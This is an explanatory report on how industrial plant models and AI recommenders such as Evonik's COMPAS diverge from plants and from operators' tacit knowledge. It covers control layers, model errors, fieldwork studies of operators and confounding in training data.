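# When the plant model and the operator disagree: gaps between AI decision support and local knowledge in industrial facilities

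## Plant models and the recommenders built on them

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and similar facilities run partly on software that calculates how best to operate them. The software uses a plant model, a set of equations or a trained network that predicts how the facility will respond when someone opens a valve or changes a flow. A recommender is a program that uses a plant model to advise the operators or to change settings itself. The operators, who run the plant in shifts from a control room, have the same instrument readings as the recommender and also know what they and their colleagues have noticed on the plant. Control engineers use the term plant-model mismatch for any difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does.

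In an invented case, a refinery's crude unit, which does the first distillation of the oil, is running at 24,000 barrels a day, and the recommender advises 25,000. It calculates that every temperature and pressure would stay within limits. The operator on shift refuses because she believes that one exchanger in the row that heats the incoming crude is fouling, with deposits building up on its tubes and choking the flow. No instrument shows this, because the only thermometer is at the end of the row and the other exchangers have so far made up the lost heat. If she is right, she has private information, a fact that matters to the decision and that the recommender lacks. But her belief may be out of date, because a maintenance crew may have cleaned that exchanger last month.

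In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026), Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says a unit that has run well for months may suddenly fall short because a heat exchanger is restricting production, an instrument is starting to plug, or the feed quality has changed. Each cause has different consequences downstream if an operator makes the recommended change without investigating it.

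### The layers of control

Control in a continuous plant comes in layers, each slower than the one beneath it. The timings below are rough and vary a good deal between plants.

The instruments and valves form the bottom layer. Instruments for flow, pressure, temperature and level typically give a new reading every second or so. Composition takes longer to measure, since an online analyser may need several minutes per reading and a laboratory result may arrive hours after sampling.

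A control loop adjusts one valve to hold one measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. It moves the valve according to the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, usually once a second or faster. A flow loop settles in seconds, while a temperature loop on a large column can take many minutes. An ordinary loop has tuning constants but no plant model, and it does not account for what neighbouring loops are doing.

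Model predictive control (MPC) sits above the loops and coordinates them. It typically recalculates about once a minute and looks ahead over tens of minutes or a few hours. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), date the first version to around 1980. An MPC controller has manipulated variables, which it can move (a steam flow, say), and controlled variables, which it must hold at a target or within limits (a temperature or a purity). In a basic version, each cycle solves a problem of this form:

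minimise Σ(ŷ − r)² + q Σ(Δu)²

Here ŷ is the predicted value of a controlled variable at some future moment, r is its target, Δu is a change in a manipulated variable, and q is a weight that an engineer chooses. The solution must also keep operation within limits, called constraints. The controller carries out only the first of the planned moves, takes new measurements, and solves the problem again.

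The weight q decides how gently the controller moves. Forbes and colleagues show one controller making the same setpoint change with five values of q, from 0.1 to 1,000, and it takes a tenfold change in q to alter the character of the response. Choosing q involves much trial and error. An operator who finds the controller too jumpy may therefore disagree with the value of q chosen during commissioning rather than with the plant model.

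Some disagreements at this layer arise when the controller is working correctly. In a papermaking example from Forbes and colleagues, two dryer steam pressures control two moisture readings. A disturbance pushes both readings off target, and one of the steam pressures reaches its upper limit. With two separate loops, the first moisture reading returns to its setpoint and the second stays off. MPC lets the first drift below its setpoint so that the second can come closer, all within about half an hour. Forbes and colleagues write that some operators will see at once what has happened but many will not, and to someone used to single loops it can look like an overreaction. Industrial controllers often have far more than the two inputs and two outputs in this example.

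Real-time optimisation (RTO) is slower again, running every few hours or once a day, often after waiting for the plant to settle. It uses a plant model to find the setpoints that give the most profit, calculated as the value of the products less the cost of feed and energy, and passes them down to MPC as targets. In the invented case, the advice to run at 25,000 barrels would come from this layer or a similar one. Above RTO, planning software works on a timescale of days to months. Evonik Oxeno (2025), a German producer of chemicals made from four-carbon molecules, announced such a system for its sites in Marl and Antwerp, with scenario simulations to guide planners.

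The safety system is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, so a fault in the control system does not disable it. When a pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit, the safety system shuts down part or all of the plant, typically within seconds, without making any predictions. This caps the harm a bad recommendation can do, but only for dangers that engineers foresaw and installed sensors to detect. A half-blocked heat exchanger, for example, may cost the refinery a lot of money without triggering a shutdown.

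### Kinds of plant model

A physical model, or first-principles model, consists of equations for the conservation of mass and energy, for reaction rates, and for how a mixture divides between liquid and vapour. Because the equations describe causes, the model can make useful predictions for conditions in which the plant has never operated, but solving them takes a lot of computing time. Some quantities in the model, such as the efficiency of a column or the activity of a catalyst, must be estimated from measurements.

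Most industrial MPC uses something simpler, a linear model fitted to data. Engineers step a valve or a setpoint, record what follows, and fit a curve to it. Forbes and colleagues note an awkward fact about these tests: the experiments that yield the best data are also the ones likely to push the process beyond its operating limits. Practitioners commonly settle for a model with three numbers, whose response to a step change Δu is

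y(t) = K Δu (1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ)) for t > θ

K is the gain, the total change in output per unit change in input. θ is the dead time before the output starts to change, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly it changes after that. Suppose a column's temperature has a gain of 2 °C per tonne of steam an hour, a dead time of 3 minutes and a time constant of 10 minutes. If the steam flow increases by one tonne an hour, the temperature stays the same for 3 minutes. It has risen by about 1.3 °C after 13 minutes and by 1.9 °C after 33. If fouling then reduces the real gain to 1.5, the controller will keep basing its predictions on a gain of 2 until someone refits the model.

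A simple model is easier to discuss in a dispute because people who are not control experts can judge whether its gain, delay and time constant are plausible. Forbes and colleagues give this as a reason for accepting some mismatch between the model and the plant. An experienced operator can say that a gain of 2 °C per tonne is too high, whereas nobody can judge a single weight in a neural network this way.

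Most industrial processes are somewhat nonlinear, so linear models don't fit them exactly. The mismatch often does little harm. Where it does more, engineers divide the operating range into regions and fit a model to each, as paper mills do for groups of paper grades of similar weight.

Hybrid or grey-box models combine physics with data. *Gray-box modeling for the optimization of chemical processes* (2019) describes the standard case, in which one unit within a larger simulated process has no predictive model, so engineers build one from physical knowledge and measured operating data. The physics helps most when the model has to predict outside the range of its data. Rebello, Nogueira and Knuutila (2026) report that a neural network for viscosity with established correlations built into it had extrapolation errors orders of magnitude smaller than networks without them. Viscosity is a single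 fluid property, though, so the result may not hold for models of a whole plant.

A surrogate model is a fast approximation trained on the outputs of a slower simulation. Engineers use simulated training data when data from the real plant lacks variety (Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues, 2023), and a plant that operators have kept steady for years provides very little variety. The surrogate runs in a fraction of a second. It is trustworthy only within its validity range, the conditions in which someone has checked it against the plant. The simulations used to train it may cover a different range. *Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* (2026) notes that most surrogates are trained on a narrow range of fixed chemical systems and operating conditions.

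### Advising the operator or acting directly

In advisory use, also called open-loop use, the recommender displays a proposal and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop use, the software writes the new setpoints itself, and the operator supervises and can adjust the limits or switch it off. MPC normally runs in closed loop. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, because that rejects the recommendation in advisory use and accepts it in closed-loop use.

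Companies tend to start with models that only advise operators. Evonik and the industrial AI vendor Imubit (2026) started a pilot in Singapore in which models fitted to plant data give operators and engineers open-loop information on catalyst life and on the balance between throughput, yield, stability and energy cost. The companies will decide on any further steps after a review. Rolf Birkhofer, who runs the digital business of the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, told Industriemagazin's *KI in der Industrie* that he expects AI to take over critical plants only step by step, with human judgement and hard safety limits in place. He sells into this market, so his warning against inflated hopes carries some weight.

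The two modes can also be layered. AspenTech, an industrial software company, offers an adviser called AVA that answers questions about the company's closed-loop MPC product. Chemical Processing describes a demonstration with a crude unit running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller's state, simulates changes to one variable after another, and ranks the resulting scenarios by how close each comes to the target. The ranking is based on the simulation, so a restriction that the simulation leaves out does not affect it.

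Operators need to pay a different kind of attention when the software runs in closed loop. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators on the same type of unit. One had a broken belt on an air-cooled heat exchanger and foresaw that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He or she manually adjusted the controller's model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator, when the feed was cut, could say only that the controller had done it. These are anecdotes, but they show that a useful correction depended on knowing both what was wrong with the plant and what the software was about to do.

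### COMPAS, from simulation to dashboard

Evonik Oxeno uses the recommender COMPAS daily at Marl and Antwerp. Evonik described it in November 2026 in *When the Plant Thinks Ahead*, an article in the company's own magazine. The best-documented application is the distillation of 1-butene, a raw material for other chemicals, from a mixture of similar four-carbon molecules. Steam boils the mixture at the bottom of a tall column, vapour rises, and part of the condensed product runs back down to wash the vapour. More boiling and washing make the product purer but use more steam. Operators usually keep the product somewhat purer than the customer requires, because the feed varies and an off-specification batch is expensive. COMPAS is meant to find the operating point that uses the least steam while still meeting the specification.

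The engineers began with a conventional simulation, built from physical equations and laboratory data on the materials, and checked it against operating data from the plant. They then ran it for more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models on the results. Evonik did not rely on plant history alone because historical data capture only a fraction of a plant's possible states, some of which have never occurred. In operation, the system takes in current process data, and within seconds its dashboard shows a recommended way to run the column. The original calculation could take hours. The operator makes the final decision.

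Evonik calls these grey-box models. By the definitions above they are closer to surrogates, since the network learns from the simulation and the plant data serve to check the simulation. The distinction affects what the million scenarios can guarantee. Write P for the plant's true response, S for the simulation's prediction and N for the network's. The total error is then

N − P = (N − S) + (S − P)

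Training the network on more simulated scenarios reduces its error in copying the simulation, but not the simulation's error in representing the plant, which only measurements from the plant can reveal. Even a network that copied the simulation perfectly would reproduce all its mistakes, such as treating a dirty heat exchanger as clean.

Distillation is a favourable place to start because it is well known and quick, accurate models of it are readily available (McBride, Sanchez Medina and Sundmacher, 2020). COMPAS also covers a reaction that joins butenes into larger molecules, and good results on the distillation column are only weak evidence that it will do well on a reactor.

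Evonik researchers published the method and both applications on 14 October 2026 in the journal *Chemical Engineering & Technology*. The main result, according to a secondhand report in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, is that daily steam consumption in the 1-butene distillation averaged 6% lower after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within its defined limits. If the measurements are sound, the column can make acceptable product with less steam than operators had been using, which fits the idea that they had been keeping a costly margin.

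It is harder to say whether the dashboard caused the saving. Daily steam use is steam per tonne multiplied by tonnes processed, so a 6% fall in throughput would produce the same figure even if steam per tonne stayed the same. Evonik reports a saving of around 6% in steam per tonne, which would rule that explanation out. Both versions can hold for the same column and period only if throughput hardly changed. Even steam per tonne depends on the composition of the feed, the weather and how recently the equipment was cleaned. Energy prices had also risen sharply, by Evonik's own account, which gives operators a reason to save steam with or without a dashboard. Chemical Processing does not report the length of the periods compared or any correction for feed, throughput or season. It says the dashboard "was associated with" the reduction, which is about as strong a claim as a simple before-and-after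 comparison allows.

Two further figures in Evonik's article need more caution. The company reports a fall of more than 8.8% in carbon dioxide emissions. If all the emissions came from raising steam at a constant rate per tonne, they would fall by the same 6%, so the larger figure presumably covers more equipment or reflects which boiler cut back. The long-term potential of 9 to 18% is the team's forecast. Evonik also has a commercial interest in how the business looks because it is trying to sell the business, though this doesn't make the 6% wrong. *Evonik-CFO rechnet mit Verkauf der C4-Chemie im ersten Quartal* (Ridder, 2026), a Dow Jones report, quotes the finance chief as hoping to have news of a sale in the first quarter of 2027.

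A better test would switch the dashboard on and off in alternating weeks, or use data from the earlier period to predict steam use from feed, throughput and weather, then compare the later period with that prediction. It would also record what the operators did with each recommendation. An average over all days mixes days when operators followed the advice with days when they ignored it, so it cannot show whether ignoring the advice wasted steam or kept the product within its limits. Evonik Oxeno is already developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would put COMPAS into closed-loop use.

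## What operators know that the instruments do not record

The crude-unit operator who turned down 25,000 barrels a day could easily explain that one of the exchangers was fouling. Operators cannot always explain what they know so easily. Someone with twenty years on a unit may walk past a pump and correctly decide that it needs attention without being able to say what they noticed.

### Tacit knowledge and its kinds

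The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning what people use in their work but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Polanyi thought this was because people rely on details without attending to them. Someone feeling their way with a stick notices the kerb at its tip rather than the pressure against their palm. An operator listening to a pump may likewise recognise a worn bearing without knowing which part of the noise indicated it.

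Polanyi also used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and physics fixes how tight the curve must be. For a small lean θ (in radians) at speed v, it is roughly

κ = gθ/v²

where κ is the curvature, one divided by the radius of the turn, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and learning it does not help anyone to stay upright.

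The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the word "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people leave it unsaid because it is secret, because it would take too long to explain, or because they don't realise that the other person lacks it. In the 1970s Collins had studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. Those that had only the published papers failed, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins attributed its limits to human brains and bodies, since a robot with good sensors can ride by applying a formula for balancing. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. To cycle in traffic, for example, a rider must know what drivers in that town expect of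 each other, which changes over time.

Relational knowledge can enter a plant model as soon as someone states it. If an operator reports that an exchanger has lost a fifth of its heat transfer, a physical model can use that number directly. Bodily knowledge must first be captured with instruments. Engineers could fix a microphone to the pump, have experienced operators label the recordings, and train a network on them, but the network would be reliable only for the kinds of fault in the recordings. Collective knowledge is the hardest to capture because software can store a crew's current conventions, but the crew may change them without telling anyone. Collins thought that only people living in a group could keep up with its collective knowledge. Language models have weakened that claim for conventions that appear in text, but nobody writes down most of what a crew says on shift.

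Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws on observation and interviews to describe what happened to workers' bodily knowledge as pulp mills moved them from the plant floor to computerised control rooms. *Digital Sand* (Østerlie and Monteiro, 2020) recounts how the workers had judged pulp by its smell, its taste and its warmth in the hand. In the control room they had figures on a screen, which many found unsettling, and they looked for ways to overcome their sense of distance from the process. Zuboff did not think the change was only a loss. She coined the verb "informate" for the way computers, besides automating a task, produce new information about it that people can analyse. Her interviews are good evidence that workers relied on touch and smell and missed them, but weaker evidence of how accurately they could judge pulp by hand compared with a meter.

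### What the knowledge is about

Sorting operators' knowledge by subject also helps anyone maintaining a plant model. The knowledge may concern the state of particular equipment, misleading sensor readings, unmeasured conditions, work in progress, or informal workarounds.

Instruments don't always measure the condition of equipment, even when it matters a great deal. Østerlie and Monteiro studied a pseudonymous North Sea oil company from 2009 to 2013. Østerlie had a desk among the production engineers in an onshore operations centre for eleven months, and the study also drew on 24 formal interviews. At one of the company's offshore plants, sand in the oil had worn away the inside of a choke, the valve that controls the flow from a well. An engineer estimated that the plant had come within hours of a disaster. The company had software to predict such wear, but calibrating it required a test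 vessel that had been full of concrete since a failed attempt to abandon a well half a year earlier.

The engineers became suspicious when the plant's waste water contained too much pollution. They compared this with the choke settings and concluded that the wells were producing more than the settings should allow. The control room then throttled back one well after another and found the faulty one on a Friday. The following Monday, the engineers saw an odd pressure change, compared it with an earlier throttling of the same well, and ordered the well shut. Only 3.5 millimetres of the valve's casing was left. Their knowledge of the plant had prevented a gas leak, but throttling the worn choke during the search had also produced a jet that bored into the casing.

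The same engineers needed to know, as part of their everyday work, which sensors gave misleading readings and when. One type of sand sensor detects sand by measuring the electrical resistance of metal probes, which rises as sand wears them down. A change in the temperature of the flow also alters the resistance, so warm oil can register as sand. Another type is a very sensitive microphone on the outside of a pipe bend, which also picks up noise from nearby machinery. These faults matter little to someone who knows about them, but an optimiser that treated the readings as accurate would throttle wells for no reason.

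Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, describe a similar case at a Brazilian nuclear plant, where they spent about 24 hours in the control room with five crews during shutdown and start-up. A signal began to oscillate as the reactor's power was rising, and the operator stopped the start-up. An instrument technician recognised the pattern. When feedwater flow is very low, small variations in it can produce false values. He suggested raising the power by 5% to get the flow out of that range, and the supervisor agreed. Someone without that knowledge could reasonably have thought it reckless to raise the power while a safety-related signal was oscillating.

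Other conditions have no sensor at all. Operators may notice a smell near a flange or a vibration in a handrail, or know that today's feed came from a different supplier. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021), a review of the psychology of plant monitoring, notes that some production processes have states that no instrument can measure and only an operator can perceive. It is easy to exaggerate the size of this group. At the Brazilian plant, a field operator on his round noticed a leak from an auxiliary tank and phoned the control room, which had no alarm for that tank. But a chart recorder on a side panel was already tracking the tank's level, and software connected to that signal could have raised the alarm before he did.

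Each shift needs to know what work maintenance crews and earlier shifts have left unfinished. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, recorded one such handover, when the plant would soon need steam from an auxiliary boiler. The outgoing foreman said that the work on boiler 1 was done and that it was "being tested". Two hours later the new foreman said only that it was "theoretically" available. The operator in charge of it then tried to start boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested, and it failed to start. He had avoided boiler 1 because field operators had told him about a scaffold next to it. The supervisor sent him to look, and half an hour later he reported that the boiler could be used despite the scaffold.

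The work permit for boiler 1 was closed, which correctly indicated that the boiler was available. The operator's private information about the scaffold was also correct, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. Asking operators for their facts separately from their conclusions would catch some errors of this kind.

Operators have more reason to keep workarounds to themselves than any other part of this knowledge. At the same plant, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose from 33 to 36 bar, above the 34 bar at which an automatic interlock blocks heat removal. The crew considered opening a breaker to bypass the interlock, which would have broken the rules, or lowering the pressure with a spray. The reactor operator said he knew a trick for doing it at lower pressure, and the departing foreman joked about cheating "the big brother". In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge of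 the secret kind. A recommender would be unlikely to learn it from the procedures.

Most workarounds are more mundane. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, studied operators at two nuclear plants during normal running. An earlier report, *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), apparently on the same fieldwork, lists 27 operators and over 200 hours of observation and interviews. Mumaw and colleagues found that readings and alarms changed all the time, so the difficulty lay in finding the changes that mattered and following them up. Designers had tended to assume that monitoring a steady plant meant watching for a rare, faint sign of trouble against a quiet background. Operators adapted the displays to suppress meaningless changes, make important readings more prominent, and produce information that the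 designers had not intended. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, calls this "finishing the design".

According to Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, operators in Canadian nuclear plants changed setpoints and alarm levels, as well as displays, as part of their monitoring. The plant history used to train a model would therefore include values that operators had chosen to make the plant easier to watch, and the training software could not distinguish them from values chosen to run the process. In a follow-up at a more automated plant, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, observers spent about 88 hours with eleven operators and concluded that computer-based control rooms require operators to know more about the interface itself. New software may therefore add to the local knowledge that a plant depends on. Neither study measured how often the operators' adjustments helped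 them catch a real fault.

### Private information and skill

Some of this knowledge is private information that an operator can pass on in a sentence. Once a colleague hears that the scaffold is still up, he or she knows as much about it as the operator does. Skill does not transfer this way, because a novice who hears an expert's conclusion can act on it but will still need the expert for the next problem.

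In Østerlie and Monteiro's study, an offshore control room operator told the onshore engineer on call during a phone call that there was sand in a separator, the vessel that splits the oil and gas. The engineer was puzzled because his screen showed no sand alarms. He picked up a vial of silt from the samples on the table, shook it, and asked what kind of sand it was, a question that took more experience to ask than to answer. The operator said it was silt, and the engineer relaxed, because silt is too fine to register on the sensors or erode the pipes. They settled the matter in about a minute by combining the operator's knowledge of what was in the separator with the engineer's knowledge of what the sensors could miss.

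Reading the sand data was closer to a skill. For years the standard response to sand had been to choke the well down, because slower flow drags less sand out of the rock. Once the software plotted readings over time, engineers could compare the curves with what geologists know about how rock fails. Repeated spikes over a low background suggested slugging (flow that comes in bursts), and choking down was still right. A steep climb suggested an avalanche (a collapse of the rock around the well), and in that case the engineers opened the choke further.

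The reason for the reversal is the weight of the column of fluid in the well. If sand raises its average density by Δρ over a height h, the extra pressure needed at the bottom just to hold the column up is

Δp = Δρ g h

In a hypothetical well 3,000 metres deep, suppose sand adds 50 kilograms to each cubic metre of fluid. Lifting the column then takes an extra 50 × 9.81 × 3,000 pascals of pressure, or nearly 15 bar. If the reservoir cannot supply it, the flow stalls and the sand falls back and fills the pipe. Choking down the well leaves even less pressure to lift the column. One engineer said she saw the sand reading rise while the down-hole pressure showed that almost nothing was flowing. She said she would normally have asked the control room to choke down the well, but this time she asked it to open the choke.

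Her instruction took one sentence to pass on, as would the rule that a steep climb means an avalanche. Applying the rule to a jagged curve and remembering the history of that particular well are harder. As one engineer told Østerlie over lunch, "A well is never simply a well." The engineers learned these skills on the job.

Private information could go into a recommender as a changed number or a tighter limit, preferably with a date. For skill, the recommender can at best receive the expert's verdicts one at a time or learn from a collection of them. But some of what begins as skill can later be recorded as information. When the sensor's manufacturer suspected that heat was causing false sand alarms, the engineers checked the alarms against temperature readings and confirmed it. They made a habit of checking the temperature, and the manufacturer later added a temperature curve to the sand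 display, where newcomers could see it. Interviews and shift logs can help get such habits recorded sooner.

### How operators come to believe things that are false

Crews don't always agree. During the cooling problem in Brazil, the outgoing foreman wanted to lower the pressure, but the arriving supervisor was not sure. Two shifts that run the same unit differently may be responding to different conditions, or one of them may be wrong. A model trained on both would learn a mixture of the two practices, which may be worse than either.

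Operators can all agree and still be wrong. In another test at the Brazilian plant, a key on the control desk had to stay in one position throughout. The procedure said it must be locked there, so the whole crew believed that it had a locking mechanism, and they turned it repeatedly trying to find one. There was no such mechanism, and someone had to hold the key by hand for about half an hour.

People can also keep relying on a rule of thumb or a judgement after the equipment or conditions it was based on have changed. Choking down had been sound advice when nobody could tell one cause of sand from another. According to the oil company's sand expert, some of the people responsible did not recognise an avalanche in the data until the pipeline was full of sand and the damage was beyond repair. The first sand sensors set off alarms when there was no sand, so the control room operators called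 the system rubbish and switched it off. They were right about that system, whose sensors were badly mounted. The manufacturer then redesigned the mounting, but by the expert's account the operators never used the system again. He was telling the story years later and somewhat theatrically, so "never" may be a slight exaggeration.

Some errors come from which cases a person gets to see. Müller and colleagues use the example of an operator on a machine that packs chocolate bars, who checks for misshapen bars only after the machine has stopped. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she does this after 50 stoppages and finds misshapen bars 20 times. It would be natural to blame the bars. But the figure to compare with is the share of misshapen bars while the machine is running well:

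P(misshapen | stoppage) = 20/50 = 40%

P(misshapen | no stoppage) = unknown

If the second figure is also 40%, the shape of the bars does not predict stoppages. She reasoned correctly from what she saw, and she could not have found the mistake from her sample. Müller and colleagues also report that people tend to repeat choices that worked the first time and to look for evidence that supports what they already think. Busy control rooms make this worse, since operators in the process industries often receive about 50 alarms an hour and cannot follow up on all of them.

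Acting on a belief can hide the evidence against it. If the crude-unit operator holds back the feed whenever she suspects fouling, the unit will run without trouble whether or not she is right, and each quiet shift will feel like confirmation. To find out whether she was right, she would have to run at the higher rate or open the exchanger.

Even experts can mistakenly feel they have important information that an algorithm has left out, as Allen and Choudhury note in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*. In their study, corporate IT support workers solved problems by hand and with a tool that listed the likeliest solutions. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least and the most experienced both tended to ignore its correct advice. In interviews, the most experienced workers said they understood the systems better than the tool did and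 felt more accountable if its advice went wrong. Running a refinery is very different from IT support, and plant operators may know more that a tool really lacks than IT staff do, but they may not feel much difference between having such knowledge and only thinking they have it.

In a refinery or an oil field, feedback is often slower as well. Nobody can see inside a choke valve while a well is producing, and measuring pipe thickness means shutting down at least part of the plant, so a wrong belief about wear can last from one maintenance shutdown to the next. The same delay affected the oil company's erosion software. Its developers had also stopped using readings from the sand sensors, which were too noisy, and used an estimate of the sand instead. The company sent the worn chokes to experts, who compared the actual wear with the prediction, and the system's chief software engineer said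 the two agreed in all nine inspections. That is a small sample, and he was proud of the product, so he may not have been impartial. People could come to trust an operator's hunch about these valves in the same way if someone wrote it down beforehand and checked it when the valve came out.

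## How a plant model comes to differ from the plant

A plant model can be wrong when engineers install it, or become wrong later as the plant changes. It can also predict every instrument reading correctly and still leave out something important. The cause matters because the remedies differ. If a thermometer is faulty, for example, refitting the model to its readings makes the model worse.

### Errors present from the start

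A model has the wrong structure when no choice of parameters would make its equations fit the plant. In a boiler, for example, a sudden rise in steam demand lowers the pressure, which makes the bubbles in the boiling water swell, so the water level rises at first and then falls. The common three-parameter model (gain, dead time and time constant) can only produce a response that moves in one direction. A controller using it cuts the water supply as the level rises, although the boiler will soon need more water. Retuning the controller doesn't correct this, so the operator keeps seeing the same wrong first move.

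An MPC controller stores a grid of small models, one for each pair of an input and an output it affects, and engineers sometimes leave one out. The control consultant Boder, in *Switching off*, lists this among the reasons for poor control. An operator might then notice that one temperature wanders whenever the controller moves a particular valve. Boder also describes controllers that work well some of the time but badly once the plant enters a region where its response is no longer close to linear.

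Other models have the right form but incorrect parameter values. Boder warns that errors in flow meters can cause fitting software to produce gains that violate conservation of mass. Suppose a model predicts that one extra tonne of feed will yield 0.7 tonnes of one product and 0.5 tonnes of the other. The predicted products weigh 0.2 tonnes more than the extra feed, and an optimiser would count that excess as product to sell.

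When a gain is wrong, the plant's response to each move is too large or too small by about the same proportion. A wrong dead time tends to make the plant swing back and forth. If the model has a dead time of 3 minutes and the real one is 7, the controller measures no response after 4 minutes, treats the shortfall as a disturbance, and makes another move. Both moves then take effect and the temperature overshoots. In the experience of Forbes and colleagues, automatic tools don't always estimate dead times accurately, especially from data collected while a controller is running.

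### Changes in the plant

Wear and fouling change the plant after engineers have fitted the model. In a heat exchanger, deposits on the tubes add a resistance R to the flow of heat:

1/U = 1/U₀ + R

Here U₀ and U are the heat transfer coefficients of the exchanger when clean and when dirty. If U₀ is 500 watts per square metre per degree and R is 0.0005 in the matching units, U falls to 400, a loss of a fifth. An operator would see the steam valve open a little further each month to reach the same temperature. Eventually the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to fall.

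Valves also wear, and a sticking valve may have a dead band, a range of small commands that do not move it. The operator finds that small adjustments do nothing. According to *Data-Driven Dead-Zone Compensation via Projection in Predictive Control Setting* (2026), the dead band produces a constant mismatch between the model and the plant once the plant has settled, and engineers can work out its size from the prediction error if it affects only one valve at a time.

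Most of the difference between a model and its plant develops slowly. The Hitachi engineers Kono and Koizumi (2023), in *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process*, assume that a continuous plant ages over several years. Forbes and colleagues also say that most chemical processes do not change quickly or often, but they cite a survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users called responding to deteriorating performance a major problem. Correcting slow drift may be easy to put off because no day looks much worse than the one before.

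New feedstock can make a model wrong within an hour. A heavier crude boils at different temperatures and may foul equipment faster, so several gains change together. Predictions go wrong on several instruments soon after someone switches tanks, which points to the feedstock as the cause. Operators usually know about the switch, but the model may have no input for it.

### What the model leaves out

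When a model leaves out a variable that affects the plant, its errors vary with that variable. They may be larger on hot afternoons, after rain, or with one supplier's material. An operator who notices such a pattern has found a good candidate for a new sensor to measure.

A more powerful network does not solve this problem. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven types of soft sensor, which are models that estimate a quantity the plant cannot measure continuously. These models estimated the sludge concentration at the bottom of a 50-metre tank in Nanjing that settles mine waste out of water. They were trained on data from normal operation, with five inputs, including the feed flow and two pressures. On new data from normal operation, their average errors ranged from about 0.02 to 0.4 in the study's scaled units. When a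 hidden change occurred, such as a failure in dosing the chemical that makes the solids settle, all seven had errors between 22.8 and 24.4. The change barely showed in the five inputs, so the models had little information about it.

A missing constraint is different because every prediction may be correct, so checking the predictions against the instruments would never reveal the omission. The model might correctly predict that a pump can deliver 10% more flow, while the operators know that the pipework shakes badly at that rate. They will see the controller repeatedly move toward the same unacceptable condition. Boder notes that such a constraint may have been missing from the start or may be new, and he recommends asking several shift operators which limits they watch and what they do when they approach one.

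### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions

A control loop holds the reading at its setpoint, whatever the true value. If a thermometer reads 3 °C low, the controller adds steam until the reading reaches the setpoint, and the column runs 3 °C too hot. The trend on the screen stays flat, so the operator is more likely to learn of the fault from a laboratory result, a mass balance that does not close, or the colour of the product. If engineers refit the model to data from this period, they build the error into it.

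Predictions may also be poor because the plant has left the model's validity range. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) makes explicit that, for a model learned from data, mathematical guarantees on the size of the mismatch apply only to a region with enough data. Boder gives a change of feed rate as a common way to leave that region. The display may not warn the operator, because it shows predictions outside the validity range to the same number of decimal places as any other. Often the best clue that the plant has left the range is that nobody on shift remembers running it that way.

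A surrogate like the ones in COMPAS also inherits any of these faults that its simulation has.

### Learning from operators' own actions

When engineers train a model on plant history, they use a record in which operators chose many of the inputs, often for reasons the record omits.

In a constructed example, a pump runs for 1,000 hours. It sometimes cavitates, which means vapour bubbles form and collapse inside it with a noise like gravel. Operators who hear this usually slow the pump to prevent an automatic shutdown, called a trip. The pump trips at most once in any hour.

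| Conditions | Speed | Hours | Trips | Trip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Full | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Cavitation noise | Full | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Cavitation noise | Slowed | 180 | 9 | 5% |

Slowing the pump during the noisy hours halves the risk of a trip. But no microphone records the noise, so the plant's data contain only the pump's speed and the trips. There were 10 trips in 820 hours at full speed (1.2%) and 9 in 180 hours with the pump slowed (5%). A model trained on these data would predict that slowing the pump makes a trip four times as likely.

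Statisticians call this confounding. The noise indicates a condition that raises the risk of a trip and also prompts the operator to slow the pump, so slowing appears mostly in dangerous hours. The question for a recommender is what would happen if it set the speed itself. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses the standard notation do(a) for an action that someone imposes, to distinguish it from one merely observed in the data. Keeping the pump at full speed whatever the noise would give

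P(trip | do(full speed)) = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If operators followed a recommender that always advised full speed, the model would predict about 12 trips in the next 1,000 hours, but the plant would have about 28. Under the operators' own practice, the plant had 19. Ten times as much data of the same kind would not correct the error, because it would also omit the noise.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, describe the general case. If z is the hidden condition, x the recorded state, u the action and x′ the next state, a model learned from an expert's record estimates

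p(x′ | x, u) = Σ p(x′ | x, z, u) p(z | x, u), summed over z

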